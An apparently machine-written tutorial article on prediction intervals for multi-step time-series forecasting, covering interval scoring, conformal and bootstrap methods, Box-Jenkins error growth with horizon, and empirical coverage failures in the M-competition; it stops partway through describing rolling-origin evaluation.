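# Bootstrap ensemble prediction intervals for time series, and how forecast error grows with the horizon

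## What a prediction interval promises, and two ways to forecast several steps ahead

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly electricity demand on a power grid. A forecaster can give a single number for each future value (a point forecast) or a range. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, say 90%. Traditionally, the width of that range comes from a formula that assumes forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. It can also come from errors the forecasting method has made. Bootstrap ensemble methods do this by training many regression models, each on its own random resample of the history, and collecting the errors on data that a model did not see. Those errors are usually for forecasts one step ahead, but many people need forecasts much further ahead.

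A grid operator decides at midnight which power stations to run over the coming day. Too little capacity risks a blackout and too much wastes fuel, so the operator wants a range for demand in each of the next 24 hours. Midnight is the forecast origin, the moment after which the forecast uses no data. The horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the hour being forecast, so 1 a.m. has $h=1$ and 6 p.m. has $h=18$. The longest horizon, $H$, is 24. Chatfield (1998) insists in *Prediction Intervals* that a forecast be labelled with both its origin and its horizon. A forecast for 6 p.m. made at midnight will usually be further off than one made at 5 p.m.

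Suppose the operator's midnight forecast for 6 p.m. is 31 gigawatts, with a 90% interval from 29 to 33. The interval's width is 4 gigawatts, and its nominal coverage is the promised 90%, written $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha=0.1$ is the allowed miss rate. One interval can't show whether the promised coverage is accurate, because demand either falls inside it or doesn't. Over 30 days, the operator issues 720 hourly intervals. If 612 of them contain the actual demand, the observed coverage is 85%, five percentage points below the nominal coverage.

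(A prediction interval is not a confidence interval, though people mix up the names. A confidence interval is for a fixed unknown quantity, such as average 6 p.m. demand, and it shrinks towards nothing as data accumulate. A prediction interval is for one particular evening, and evenings go on varying however long the record.)

### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone is a poor target. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval nine times in ten and an absurd one the tenth time has 90% coverage and has told the operator nothing. The interval score, or Winkler score, charges for width and for misses together. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$,

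$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>u\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better in this form, which is the one Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, uses. With $\alpha=0.1$ the penalty factor is 20, so for the operator's interval:

- demand of 32 gigawatts gives $S=33-29=4$;
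- demand of 33.5 gigawatts gives $S=4+20\times 0.5=14$.

A wider interval, from 28 to 34, would score 6 on both evenings. The narrow interval is better if it misses by half a gigawatt one evening in ten, for an average score of 5, but worse if it misses by that much three evenings in ten, for an average of 7.

The factor $2/\alpha$ determines how much probability the interval with the lowest expected score leaves outside each limit. Raising the upper limit by a tiny amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the score every evening and subtracts $2\delta/\alpha$ on each evening when demand would have ended above the limit. These changes balance on average when demand exceeds the limit with probability $\alpha/2$, and the same reasoning applies to the lower limit. So a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score does best by reporting the interval they actually believe has 5% of the probability above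 it and 5% below.

### Ninety percent of what?

The words "90% coverage" can carry three different promises, and they come apart badly in practice.

Marginal coverage is an average over all occasions. Suppose one day in ten is very hot. If the operator's intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time on ordinary days and 45% of the time on hot ones, the average is $0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 45\%=90\%$, so the intervals have the promised marginal coverage.

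Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, given the circumstances at hand. In this example it is 45% on a hot day, and hot days may be when the grid is under strain. Most users think they are getting conditional coverage. However, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee it exactly for every individual case without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Methods that make no such assumptions can guarantee only marginal coverage or something between marginal and conditional coverage.

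Joint coverage is the probability that all the intervals hold at once. The operator who wants the whole day to stay inside the band needs all 24 hourly intervals to hold. If misses at different hours were independent, the probability of that would be $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. But a day that runs above forecast at 5 p.m. probably does so at 6 p.m. too, so misses cluster and the true probability is higher than 8%, though it can never exceed 90%. Chatfield makes the same point with monthly sales, where a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year leaves the chance of at least one miss well above 5%.

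### Noise, residuals and forecast errors

Any method that sets its width from errors has to say which errors. Three quantities go by that name.

A small model shows the difference. Let $y_t$ be demand in hour $t$, measured in gigawatts above the usual level for that hour, and suppose it follows a first-order autoregressive model,

$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t .$$

Each hour's excess is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous hour's excess plus fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$. Suppose the true $\phi$ is 0.8. The operator doesn't know this, fits the model to the record up to midnight, and estimates $\phi$ as 0.9. Demand was 2.0 above normal at both 11 p.m. and midnight.

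- The noise at midnight was $2.0-0.8\times 2.0=0.4$. Nobody can observe it, because nobody knows the true $\phi$.
- The residual at midnight is the observed value minus the fitted model's value, $2.0-0.9\times 2.0=0.2$. The operator can compute it, but the midnight value helped to determine the 0.9.
- The out-of-sample forecast error arrives an hour later. The forecast for 1 a.m. is $0.9\times 2.0=1.8$. Demand turns out to be 1.3 above normal, so the error is $-0.5$, of which $-0.3$ is noise and the rest comes from having the wrong $\phi$.

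The residual in this example is smaller than the noise and the forecast error is larger. The numbers are invented, but that is the usual direction. Fitting picks the coefficients that make the residuals small on the available data, partly by following the noise. OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* notes that the residuals of a linear regression with an intercept sum to zero. This is true however badly the model forecasts. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* warns that residual statistics may understate future errors. The risk is greatest when a model has many parameters and the record is short, or when the analyst picked the model from a large set because its residuals were smallest. A flexible machine-learning model can have residuals close to zero without forecasting any better.

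Chatfield adds a reason unrelated to fitting, which is that the model may be wrong or the process may change after the origin. He also notes that a residual is a one-step quantity. The operator can therefore fairly compare it with the error at 1 a.m. but not with the error at 6 p.m.

### Two routes to the third hour

So how does a model that relates one hour to the next produce a forecast for 3 a.m.? Suppose now that the operator uses the last two hours as inputs and fits

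$$\hat y_{t+1}=0.6\,y_t+0.3\,y_{t-1}.$$

With 2.0 at both 11 p.m. and midnight, the forecast for 1 a.m. is $1.2+0.6=1.8$. The 2 a.m. forecast needs the 1 a.m. value, which does not exist yet, so the operator uses the forecast instead: $0.6\times 1.8+0.3\times 2.0=1.68$. The 3 a.m. forecast uses the forecasts for 2 a.m. and 1 a.m.: $0.6\times 1.68+0.3\times 1.8\approx 1.55$. This is an iterated forecast, which many authors call recursive. By the third hour, no observed value enters the formula directly. As Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) point out in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, this always happens once the horizon exceeds the number of past values the model takes in. An error in an early forecast passes into every later one.

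A direct forecast avoids the feedback. The operator goes back to the record, pairs each two-hour stretch with the value three hours later, and fits a separate model to those pairs. It might come out as

$$\hat y_{t+3}=0.5\,y_t+0.2\,y_{t-1},$$

which gives $1.0+0.4=1.4$ for 3 a.m. from observed values alone. The 2 a.m. forecast needs its own model too, and a full day needs 24 of them. Since each model learns without reference to the others, neighbouring forecasts can disagree for no good reason. Ben Taieb and colleagues describe the case where the best forecast is a smooth trend and the direct method produces a broken curve.

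The two routes also minimise different errors in training. In the plain iterated strategy, as *Forecasting* (2020) describes it, training minimises the one-step error, even if the user only cares about hour 24. Training a direct model minimises the error at the horizon where the operator will use it. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which is about electric load, presents both routes as usable with any architecture. Which does better depends on the data and on how wrong the one-step model is.

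### The bootstrap on five numbers

The operator has only one history and wants to know how much the fitted model might have changed if that history had been slightly different. The bootstrap estimates this by drawing new samples from the observed data.

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 have a mean of 4. To resample them, we draw five times, putting each number back after drawing it. One resample is 2, 9, 9, 3, 1, with mean 4.8. Another is 1, 1, 2, 5, 3, with mean 2.4. After a few thousand resamples, the means form a distribution centred on 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.26, which estimates how much the mean of five observations might vary by chance. The procedure doesn't require the numbers to follow a bell curve. We can also use it to estimate how much a regression model would vary, by refitting the model to resamples of the training data.

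The number 5 is missing from the first resample. Any given number is missing from a resample of five with probability $(4/5)^5$, about one third. The missing observation wasn't used to train the model fitted to that resample, so it is a fair test of that model.

Drawing numbers one at a time destroys their order, which is a problem for hourly demand but not for five unrelated measurements. A block bootstrap instead draws runs of consecutive observations, so each run keeps whatever link there was between neighbours. With runs of two, the possible draws here are (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 9).

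### Split conformal prediction and what it assumes

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a quantile of past errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the simplest version, split conformal prediction, which comes down to three steps:

1. Split the data in two, and fit any model to the first part.
2. Use the model to predict the $n$ observations in the second part, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
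3. Sort these errors, take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ counting from the smallest, call it $\hat q$, and report the new prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

With 19 calibration errors and $\alpha=0.1$, the position is $0.9\times 20=18$, so $\hat q$ is the second largest error. If the data are exchangeable, the interval contains the new value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If ties between errors are also impossible, the probability is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. These bounds hold for any sample size and any model, though a poor model gives wide intervals. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the position is past the end of the list, and the only 90% interval the method can give is infinite.

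Observations are exchangeable if they are equally likely to appear in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the fifth card is as likely to be the highest as the first card is. They are not independent, though, since drawing an ace makes another ace less likely. The guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability, which makes the new error equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks when it is ranked with the 19 calibration errors. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18 in 20, or exactly 90%.

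The promise is marginal, and in this basic version $\hat q$ is the same on mild days and hot ones.

Time series break the assumption in two ways, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. First, nearby values are related, as when hot days follow hot days. If the calibration set comes from a long mild spell and the forecasts begin just after a sudden heat spike, the new error is not a random draw from the old ones. Second, the process itself can change. If a viral video on 1 December permanently triples a website's daily traffic, the errors from January to November describe a process that no longer exists.

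Strong mixing can stand in for exchangeability. A series is strongly mixing if the dependence between its past and its future fades to zero as the gap between them grows. More exactly, for any event that depends only on the series up to now and any event that depends only on the series from $k$ steps ahead onwards, the probability that both happen differs from the product of their separate probabilities by at most a bound that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. In the autoregressive model above, with $\phi=0.8$, the correlation between values $k$ hours apart is $0.8^k$, which is 0.11 after ten hours and below 0.005 after a day. With normally distributed noise, that series is strongly mixing but not exchangeable. A series can also be exchangeable but not strongly mixing. For example, if a coin toss at the start fixes the level of a series permanently and independent noise is added, every ordering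 is equally likely, but values far apart still depend on each other through the toss.

For stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, Stocker and colleagues show that the coverage of split conformal intervals can fall below the stated level, but only slightly when the influence of past values fades quickly. They add that this result offers limited protection when the distribution shifts. Forecasting many steps ahead raises a further problem even in a stable series, because one-hour errors are no guide to the error at hour 18, so the calibration errors have to come from the same horizon as the forecast.

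## How forecast errors grow when the model is right

For linear models, an exact formula gives the growth of the forecast error from one step ahead to 18. It comes from the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins's 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. Their ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models express each value as a linear combination of past values and past noise, after taking differences between successive values if necessary. The theory assumes that the forecaster knows the model exactly, so the formula gives the error growth that remains even when the model is right. In a later edition, the chapter *Forecasting* justifies this assumption on the grounds that errors in the estimated coefficients do little harm unless the record is short.

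### The error as a sum of future shocks

Take the autoregressive model of hourly demand again, $y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. Forecasters often call the noise $\varepsilon_t$ a shock, because it is the part of the value at time $t$ that nobody could have predicted an hour earlier. Shocks have mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every step, and no correlation with one another. Substituting the model into itself gives the value two hours after the origin,

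$$y_{t+2}=\phi(\phi\,y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1})+\varepsilon_{t+2}=\phi^2y_t+\varepsilon_{t+2}+\phi\,\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

and doing this $h-1$ times gives

$$y_{t+h}=\phi^h y_t+\varepsilon_{t+h}+\phi\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+\phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

At the origin the operator knows $y_t$ and none of the later shocks. Each of those has an expected value of zero, so the best forecast is $\phi^h y_t$ and the error is everything else on the right-hand side. Any ARIMA model has an error of the same form, with general weights $\psi_j$ in place of the powers of $\phi$:

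$$e_{t+h|t}=\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j\,\varepsilon_{t+h-j},\qquad \psi_0=1.$$

The subscript $t+h|t$ means "for time $t+h$, from origin $t$". The weight $\psi_j$ is the amount that a one-unit shock adds to the series $j$ steps later, so we can find the weights by following one such shock through the model. In the operator's two-hour model, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.3, the shock adds 0.6 after one hour and $0.6\times0.6+0.3=0.66$ after two.

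To get the variance, square the sum and take expectations. Every product of two different shocks averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_{t+h|t})=\sigma^2\left(1+\psi_1^2+\psi_2^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right).$$

For the operator's 3 a.m. forecast, the bracket is $1+0.36+0.4356\approx1.80$. The error's standard deviation is therefore 1.34 times what it is one hour ahead.

No linear forecast can do better than this. Pollock's lecture notes *Forecasting* have a short proof, which starts from a forecast that puts arbitrary weights $\rho_j$ on the past shocks. Its mean squared error is

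$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2+\sigma^2\sum_{j=h}^{\infty}(\psi_j-\rho_j)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first sum, because it comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second sum is zero if $\rho_j=\psi_j$, so that is the best choice.

If the shocks are normally distributed, the forecast error is too, and the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645 times the square root of the error variance. If they aren't, the variance formula still holds, but 1.645 is generally no longer the right multiplier for a 90% interval.

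### Using the one-step width at every horizon

For the first-order autoregressive model, the squared weights form a geometric series, and the variance of the $h$-step forecast error is $\sigma^2(1-\phi^{2h})/(1-\phi^2)$. If $\phi=0.9$ and the shocks are normal with standard deviation 1, an interval of plus or minus 1.645 around the forecast covers 90% of outcomes one step ahead. The table gives its coverage at longer horizons, along with the coverage of an interval widened in proportion to the square root of $h$, a popular shortcut.

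| Horizon $h$ | Standard deviation of the error | Coverage of the one-step width | Coverage of the one-step width times $\sqrt h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 78% | 92% |
| 5 | 1.85 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 56% | 98% |
| 24 | 2.29 | 53% | over 99.9% |

A 90% interval that uses the one-step width misses more than 40% of the time at ten steps. This happens even though the model is the true one, its coefficient is exact and the shocks are normal. The interval is too narrow because its width comes from one-step errors, and errors grow with the horizon.

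Most of the coverage loss happens early. Coverage has already dropped by 12 points at the second step, and it drops by only three points between steps 10 and 24. The standard deviation of the forecast error approaches a ceiling of $1/\sqrt{1-0.81}\approx2.29$, the standard deviation of the series itself, while the forecast $0.9^h y_t$ shrinks towards the long-run mean of zero. Far enough ahead, the current value is useless, and the best a forecaster can do is give the mean and the usual spread around it.

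The ceiling comes sooner when $\phi$ is closer to zero. Miller and Hickman (1973), in *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, explained the Box–Jenkins approach to actuaries, and one of their examples was a hypothetical series with $\phi$ estimated at $-0.56$. The approximate 95% interval was 17.0 units wide one step ahead, 19.5 at two steps and 20.5 at both four and five. (They had held back five later values to check the forecasts, and the very first, 114.75, fell outside its interval of 95.6 to 112.6. The other four fell inside.)

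For some models, the prediction interval doesn't widen with the horizon. Cryer and Chan's chapter *Forecasting* fits a yearly cosine curve to monthly average temperatures from 1964 to 1975, treating departures from the curve as independent from month to month. The forecast for June 1976 is 68.3°F, with a 95% prediction interval of about ±7.3°F. The formula gives the same width for a June ten years later, because one month's departure doesn't help predict the next month's. This assumes the curve doesn't change.

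### The square-root rule

A random walk is the autoregressive model with $\phi=1$, so each value is the previous one plus a shock. Shocks never fade, so every weight $\psi_j$ equals 1 and the forecast error variance at horizon $h$ is $h\sigma^2$. The standard deviation therefore grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the horizon. Cryer and Chan's chapter shows that the variance grows without limit for all nonstationary ARIMA models, meaning those that need differencing.

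The square-root rule is easy to remember and needs only a one-step error, so people apply it to series that are not random walks. With $\phi=0.9$, the square-root interval at ten steps is 47% wider than the correct one and covers 98% of outcomes instead of 90%. Not widening the interval at all is worse. Under the interval score (lower is better), the correct interval averages 8.9 at ten steps, the square-root interval 10.6 and the one-step width 14.3.

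The square-root rule can also make intervals too narrow. When changes in a series tend to continue in the same direction, the effect of a shock keeps growing, the weights exceed 1, and errors grow faster than the square root of $h$. Miller and Hickman also studied monthly interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1956 to 1969. They found that a rise in one month tended to be followed by a smaller rise in the next. Their weights climb from 1 to 1.38, 1.58 and eventually about 1.78. The 95% interval runs from 5.83% to 6.72% one month ahead, and from 4.89% to 8.00% six months ahead. Its width grows from 0.89 to 3.11 percentage points, whereas the square-root rule would have given about 2.2 at six months.

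Course notes from Purdue University, also titled *Forecasting*, have a more extreme case, a model in which each change is 0.8 times the previous change plus a shock. The standard deviation of the error, as a multiple of its one-step value, is 2.06 at two steps, 4.35 at four and 6.62 at six. The square-root rule gives 2.45 at six steps, so with normal shocks, a 90% interval widened by that rule would cover only about 46% of outcomes.

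Chatfield calls the rule the best-known of several "approximate" formulas for the variance, and advises against all of them. The rule is exact for a random walk, but he warns that it can be seriously wrong in other cases. He also considers it unnecessary, since a forecaster without a theoretical formula can usually use past errors or resampling instead.

### Exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing, a widely used method, has a formula for forecast error almost as short as the square-root rule. The method keeps a running level and, after each observation, moves it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the new value. The latest level is the forecast for every horizon. If $\lambda=0.3$, the level is 100 and the new observation is 110, all forecasts become 103.

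Suppose the data really behave this way, so that a fraction $\lambda$ of each shock is permanent and the rest is gone at the next step. (In ARIMA terms, this is a model whose first differences depend on the current and previous shocks.) The error $h$ steps ahead then has the final shock in full plus a fraction $\lambda$ of each of the $h-1$ shocks before it, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_{t+h|t})=\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\lambda^2\right].$$

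Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the random walk, and $\lambda=0$ gives intervals of constant width. At $\lambda=0.3$, the standard deviation ten steps ahead is $\sqrt{1+9\times0.09}\approx1.35$ times the one-step value, compared with 3.16 times under the square-root rule.

At the same $\sigma$, the smoothing model has a smaller forecast error variance than the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ until the 49th step, even though its variance grows without limit and the autoregression's does not. Knowing that a series is nonstationary therefore doesn't help much in judging how wide its intervals are at the horizons most people use.

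Many businesses apply exponential smoothing to hundreds of series without checking whether the matching model holds for each. Chatfield thinks using the formula is still reasonable if the one-step errors show no obvious autocorrelation (correlation with their own earlier values) and the data have no trend or other feature that the method leaves out.

### When the interval narrows with distance

In a linear model, each extra step adds a squared weight to the variance of the forecast error. A square can't be negative, so the interval never narrows as the horizon grows. This holds because a shock has the same effect wherever the series is, and the shocks are equally variable at all times. If either condition fails, the interval can narrow as well as widen.

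Forecast error can shrink as the horizon grows, and multiplicative seasonal methods are a common example. Holt–Winters is a form of exponential smoothing that also tracks a trend and a seasonal pattern. Its multiplicative version forecasts sales as a level times a factor for the month. Suppose a shop's factor is 1.6 in December and 0.7 in January, and that, for forecasts made in October, the standard deviation of the error in the level is 5 for December and 6 for January. The error in the level grows, but the standard deviation of the resulting error in sales falls from $1.6\times5=8$ for December to $0.7\times6=4.2$ for January. Chatfield, who worked out the variances for this method with Yar, reports that the intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak. He attributes this to the forecasts not being linear combinations of past observations.

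Other nonlinear models can also have a forecast error variance that falls at a longer horizon. For example, while a reservoir is filling after a storm, an extra centimetre of water today is still there tomorrow, but once the water reaches the spillway, most of any excess runs off. If a deviation carries over in full from the first day to the second, only a fifth of it carries over from the second to the third, and each day adds a fresh shock of variance 1, then the variance is 1 on the first day, $1+1=2$ on the second, and $1+0.2^2\times2=1.08$ on the third. A forecast made at the start of the storm should therefore have a narrower interval for the third day than for the second.

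(Averaged over many origins, this can't happen to the best possible forecasts of a stationary series. The forecaster who is two days away from an outcome has everything that the forecaster three days away had, and could ignore the extra day of data. So the average squared error can't be larger at the shorter horizon. An individual origin, such as the start of a storm, is another matter.)

Changing volatility has a similar effect. Miller and Hickman plot daily stock returns from 1963 to 1971 that stay around zero while their spread changes from one period to another. If high volatility tends to subside, a forecast made during a volatile week should have a wider interval for tomorrow's return than for the return on a day several months away.

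Chatfield also notes that the future value in a nonlinear model is generally not normally distributed. Its distribution can have two peaks, in which case a sensible interval may consist of two separate ranges. The formula with 1.645 then gives the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. Where taking logarithms makes the model linear, the interval can be calculated for the logarithm and converted back to the original units. If the 95% limits for the logarithm are the forecast plus or minus 0.2, and the forecast converts back to 100, the limits become 82 and 122. This interval still has 95% probability, and its asymmetry correctly reflects the errors.

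### Errors from neighbouring origins overlap

So far the errors have all come from a single forecast origin. Someone who makes a new forecast every hour collects a series of $h$-step errors, and these are correlated with each other even if the model is perfect.

The reason is that they share shocks. A five-hour forecast made at midnight has an error built from the shocks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 a.m. The one made at 1 a.m. has an error built from the shocks of 2 to 6 a.m., so the two errors have four shocks in common. The forecast made at 4 a.m. shares only the 5 a.m. shock with the one made at midnight, and the forecast made at 5 a.m. shares none. In general, errors from origins $k$ steps apart have $h-k$ shocks in common, and their covariance is

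$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1-k}\psi_j\,\psi_{j+k}\quad\text{for }k<h,$$

and zero for $k\ge h$. A series whose correlation stops dead after lag $h-1$ in this way is a moving-average process of order $h-1$, or MA($h-1$) for short. One-step errors are MA(0), which means that they are uncorrelated.

In the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, five-step errors one origin apart have a correlation of 0.79. The correlation falls to 0.58, 0.38 and 0.19 at two, three and four origins apart, and is zero from five onwards. A miss at one origin therefore makes a miss at the next more likely, so a run of misses is not proof that the forecasting has broken down. The correlation also makes the average of 100 successive five-step errors about as uncertain as the average of 20 independent ones.

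A forecaster cannot use the correlation to improve an optimal forecast. At 5 a.m., the most recent five-hour error available is that of the forecast made at midnight, and it has no shock in common with the error of the forecast about to be made. If errors $h$ or more origins apart are correlated, the forecasts were not optimal and can be improved.

Errors at different horizons from the same origin are also correlated, which is why misses cluster within a day. In the same autoregression, the errors five and six steps ahead have a correlation of 0.86.

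The MA($h-1$) result is long established for stationary series. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extend it to autoregressions that may be nonlinear. In their setting, each value is a function of a fixed number of past values and of other predictors, plus a shock that can't be predicted from the past, and the function can change at every step.

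Their argument approximates the function by a straight line around the forecast. To a first approximation, the error at hour three is then a new shock plus the errors at hours one and two, each multiplied by the slope of the function with respect to that hour's value. The error at hour two is in turn a new shock plus a multiple of the error at hour one, which is itself just a shock. Substituting each error into the next leaves only shocks and a remainder:

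$$e_{t+h|t}=U_{t,h}+\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\theta_{t,h,j}\,\varepsilon_{t+h-j},\qquad \theta_{t,h,0}=1.$$

This is the Box–Jenkins sum with two changes. The weights $\theta_{t,h,j}$ depend on the origin, because the slopes do, and a remainder, $U_{t,h}$, collects the error from approximating the functions with straight lines. An earlier version of the proof dropped this remainder, but the latest one bounds it. If the functions are linear in the past values, the remainder is exactly zero, even if the coefficients change over time. Otherwise its size depends on how sharply the functions curve and how large the errors at shorter horizons are. Halving the shocks halves the main terms and cuts the bound on the remainder to about a quarter, so the approximation is good when shocks are small. When the slopes are steep, the bound can grow geometrically with the horizon, and Wang and Hyndman acknowledge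 that it may then be uninformative.

The linear approximation affects the weights more than the lag at which correlation between errors stops. If the forecast is the true conditional mean, its error averages zero whatever happened up to the origin, and any error from $h$ or more steps earlier is already known by then. Correlation therefore stops after lag $h-1$ even without the approximation. The linear version adds a simple model of the errors, which Wang and Hyndman use to motivate AcMCP, a method for adjusting intervals as outcomes arrive.

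## Intervals that proved too narrow, and past errors measured at each horizon (from 1971)

The error formulas give the right interval width when the forecaster knows the true model, which nobody does for real series. Forecasters can still test the intervals by counting how many outcomes fall outside them. The M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982, made this possible on a large scale. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues had experts in 24 forecasting methods forecast up to 1,001 series, up to six steps ahead for annual series, eight for quarterly and 18 for monthly.

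Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, counted the observations that fell outside the intervals. The number was about what theory predicts in the period used for fitting, but far higher in the forecast period for the great majority of series, methods and horizons.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, gives the figures by horizon for one method, exponential smoothing with a trend that flattens out. He didn't use a formula for how the error grows. He fitted the model once to each series, then measured the standard deviation of its residuals separately at one step, two steps and so on. His "normal" intervals multiply each of those by the usual bell-curve figure, so they widen as fast as the model's own multi-step residuals do. They still miss far too often, as the percentages of outcomes inside them show:

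| Horizon | Normal, 90% target | Normal, 95% target | Chebyshev, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 82.0% | 96.4% |
| 6 | 66.3% | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| 7 | 71.5% | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 77.2% | 97.7% |
| 18 | 70.2% | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| All horizons | 72.7% | 78.2% | 96.4% |

A 95% interval should miss one time in 20. Gardner's normal intervals missed about one time in seven at the first step and more than one time in four at the sixth.

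The apparent recovery in coverage at the seventh step is probably due to the annual series, which had the worst coverage and stop at six steps. In a subset of 111 series, the normal 95% intervals contained 63% of outcomes for annual series, 72% for quarterly and 80% for monthly. Short histories partly explain the low coverage, since the annual series averaged only 20 fitted observations. But even the series with more than 60 fitted observations reached only 80%.

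Formula-based intervals did about as badly. Gardner cites a study by Lusk and Belhadjali in which 95% intervals from Box–Jenkins models contained only about 80% of outcomes on the same 111 series.

### How much larger the forecast errors were

Gardner's coverage figures give a rough measure of how far the residuals understate the forecast errors. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, 86.2% coverage from a 95% interval would mean that their standard deviation was about 1.3 times that of the residuals, and the 71.8% coverage at six steps would mean about 1.8 times. So the gap between residuals and forecast errors grew with the horizon, at least over the first six steps.

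(These ratios are only a guide, because the errors weren't normal. Gardner reports that Makridakis and Winkler could find no distribution that fitted the errors of the 1,001 series reasonably well.)

Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post‐Sample Forecasting Errors*, distinguish clearly between residuals and post-sample errors. They complain that statistical theory had concentrated on residuals, even though forecast users should care most about post-sample errors.

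Gardner widened the intervals using the Chebyshev inequality, which states that no distribution can have more than $1/k^2$ of its probability further than $k$ standard deviations from the mean. To leave at most 5% outside, $k$ must be $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ instead of the 1.96 used for a normal distribution, which makes the interval 2.3 times as wide. In the table, these intervals come close to their target coverage at every horizon.

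This success was partly luck. The inequality holds for any error distribution, but only if the standard deviation is right, and here the standard deviations came from residuals and were too small. The extra width happened to be about enough to make up for that. Gardner acknowledges that the method might not work as well on other data. Chatfield objects that 95% intervals widened in ways like this can become so wide that the user learns little from them except that the future is uncertain.

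### Why the intervals miss

Chatfield lists several reasons for the narrowness, and they differ a lot in importance.

One reason intervals are too narrow is that the forecaster has to estimate the model's coefficients. If the autoregression has a true $\phi$ of 0.85 and the forecaster estimates 0.82, the ten-step standard deviation will be 7% too small. Chatfield considers this a minor problem except in records shorter than about 50 observations, where it is worse if the model has many coefficients and the horizon is long. Bootstrap methods can correct for it.

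Choosing the wrong model does more damage, and it is easy to do. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, simulated series of 120 observations. The Akaike criterion, a standard way to choose how many past values a model should include, picked the right number 72% of the time when the true number was one and 53% of the time when it was three. For series generated by the autoregression with $\phi=0.85$, which always returns to its mean, a common test failed to rule out a random walk about 70% of the time.

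That mistake matters more at long horizons, where the two models' intervals differ most. Chatfield gives an example in which a stationary and a nonstationary model both fitted the same data plausibly. The nonstationary model's intervals were much wider and turned out to be more realistic.

Forecasters usually search through many models, keep the one that fits best and then calculate the interval as though they had known the model from the start. Chatfield calls this illogical, since by searching they admit that they didn't know it. He describes a study by Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the forecast variance to uncertainty about the future under the chosen model, which is normally the only part an interval includes. An interval based on only 20%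 of the variance is less than half as wide as it should be, because $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$.

The problem is worse with flexible models. Chatfield and Faraway fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of the one-step forecast errors was typically about twice that of the residuals. The ratio was higher for more complicated networks, because they fitted the past better and forecast worse.

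Conditions can also change after the forecast origin, as they did for many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis. No interval width based on past data is safe against such changes. In one of Gardner's quarterly series, the trend turned sharply just as the forecast began, and only three of the eight outcomes fell inside the normal 95% interval.

Chatfield's remaining reasons are that errors may be skewed or have heavy tails, and that some models need forecasts of their inputs. A grid operator whose model uses temperature has to forecast the temperature too, and an interval calculated as if that forecast were exact will be too narrow.

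Chatfield still prefers the formula with a normal distribution where one exists, because it is simple. He advises using 90% or 80% intervals rather than 95% ones, to avoid the tails, and stating the assumptions. This is reasonable for a well-behaved series, but Gardner's figures show that it doesn't solve the problem. His normal 90% intervals fell 17 percentage points short of 90% coverage overall, a slightly larger shortfall than that of the 95% ones.

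### Collecting errors from past origins

A remedy already existed. In 1971 W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed measuring the errors that a method would have made if the forecaster had been using it all along. Forecasters now call the exercise rolling-origin evaluation. As Gardner and Chatfield describe it, it goes like this:

1. Fit the model to the early part of the record.
2. From the end of that part, forecast every horizon from 1 to $H$, and subtract each forecast from the value that actually followed.
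3. Add one observation to the early part, refit the model and forecast again. Continue until the record runs out.
4. Sort the errors separately for each horizon. For a 90% interval, find the value with 5% of the errors below it and the value with 5% above it.
5. Add those two values to the new forecast for that horizon.

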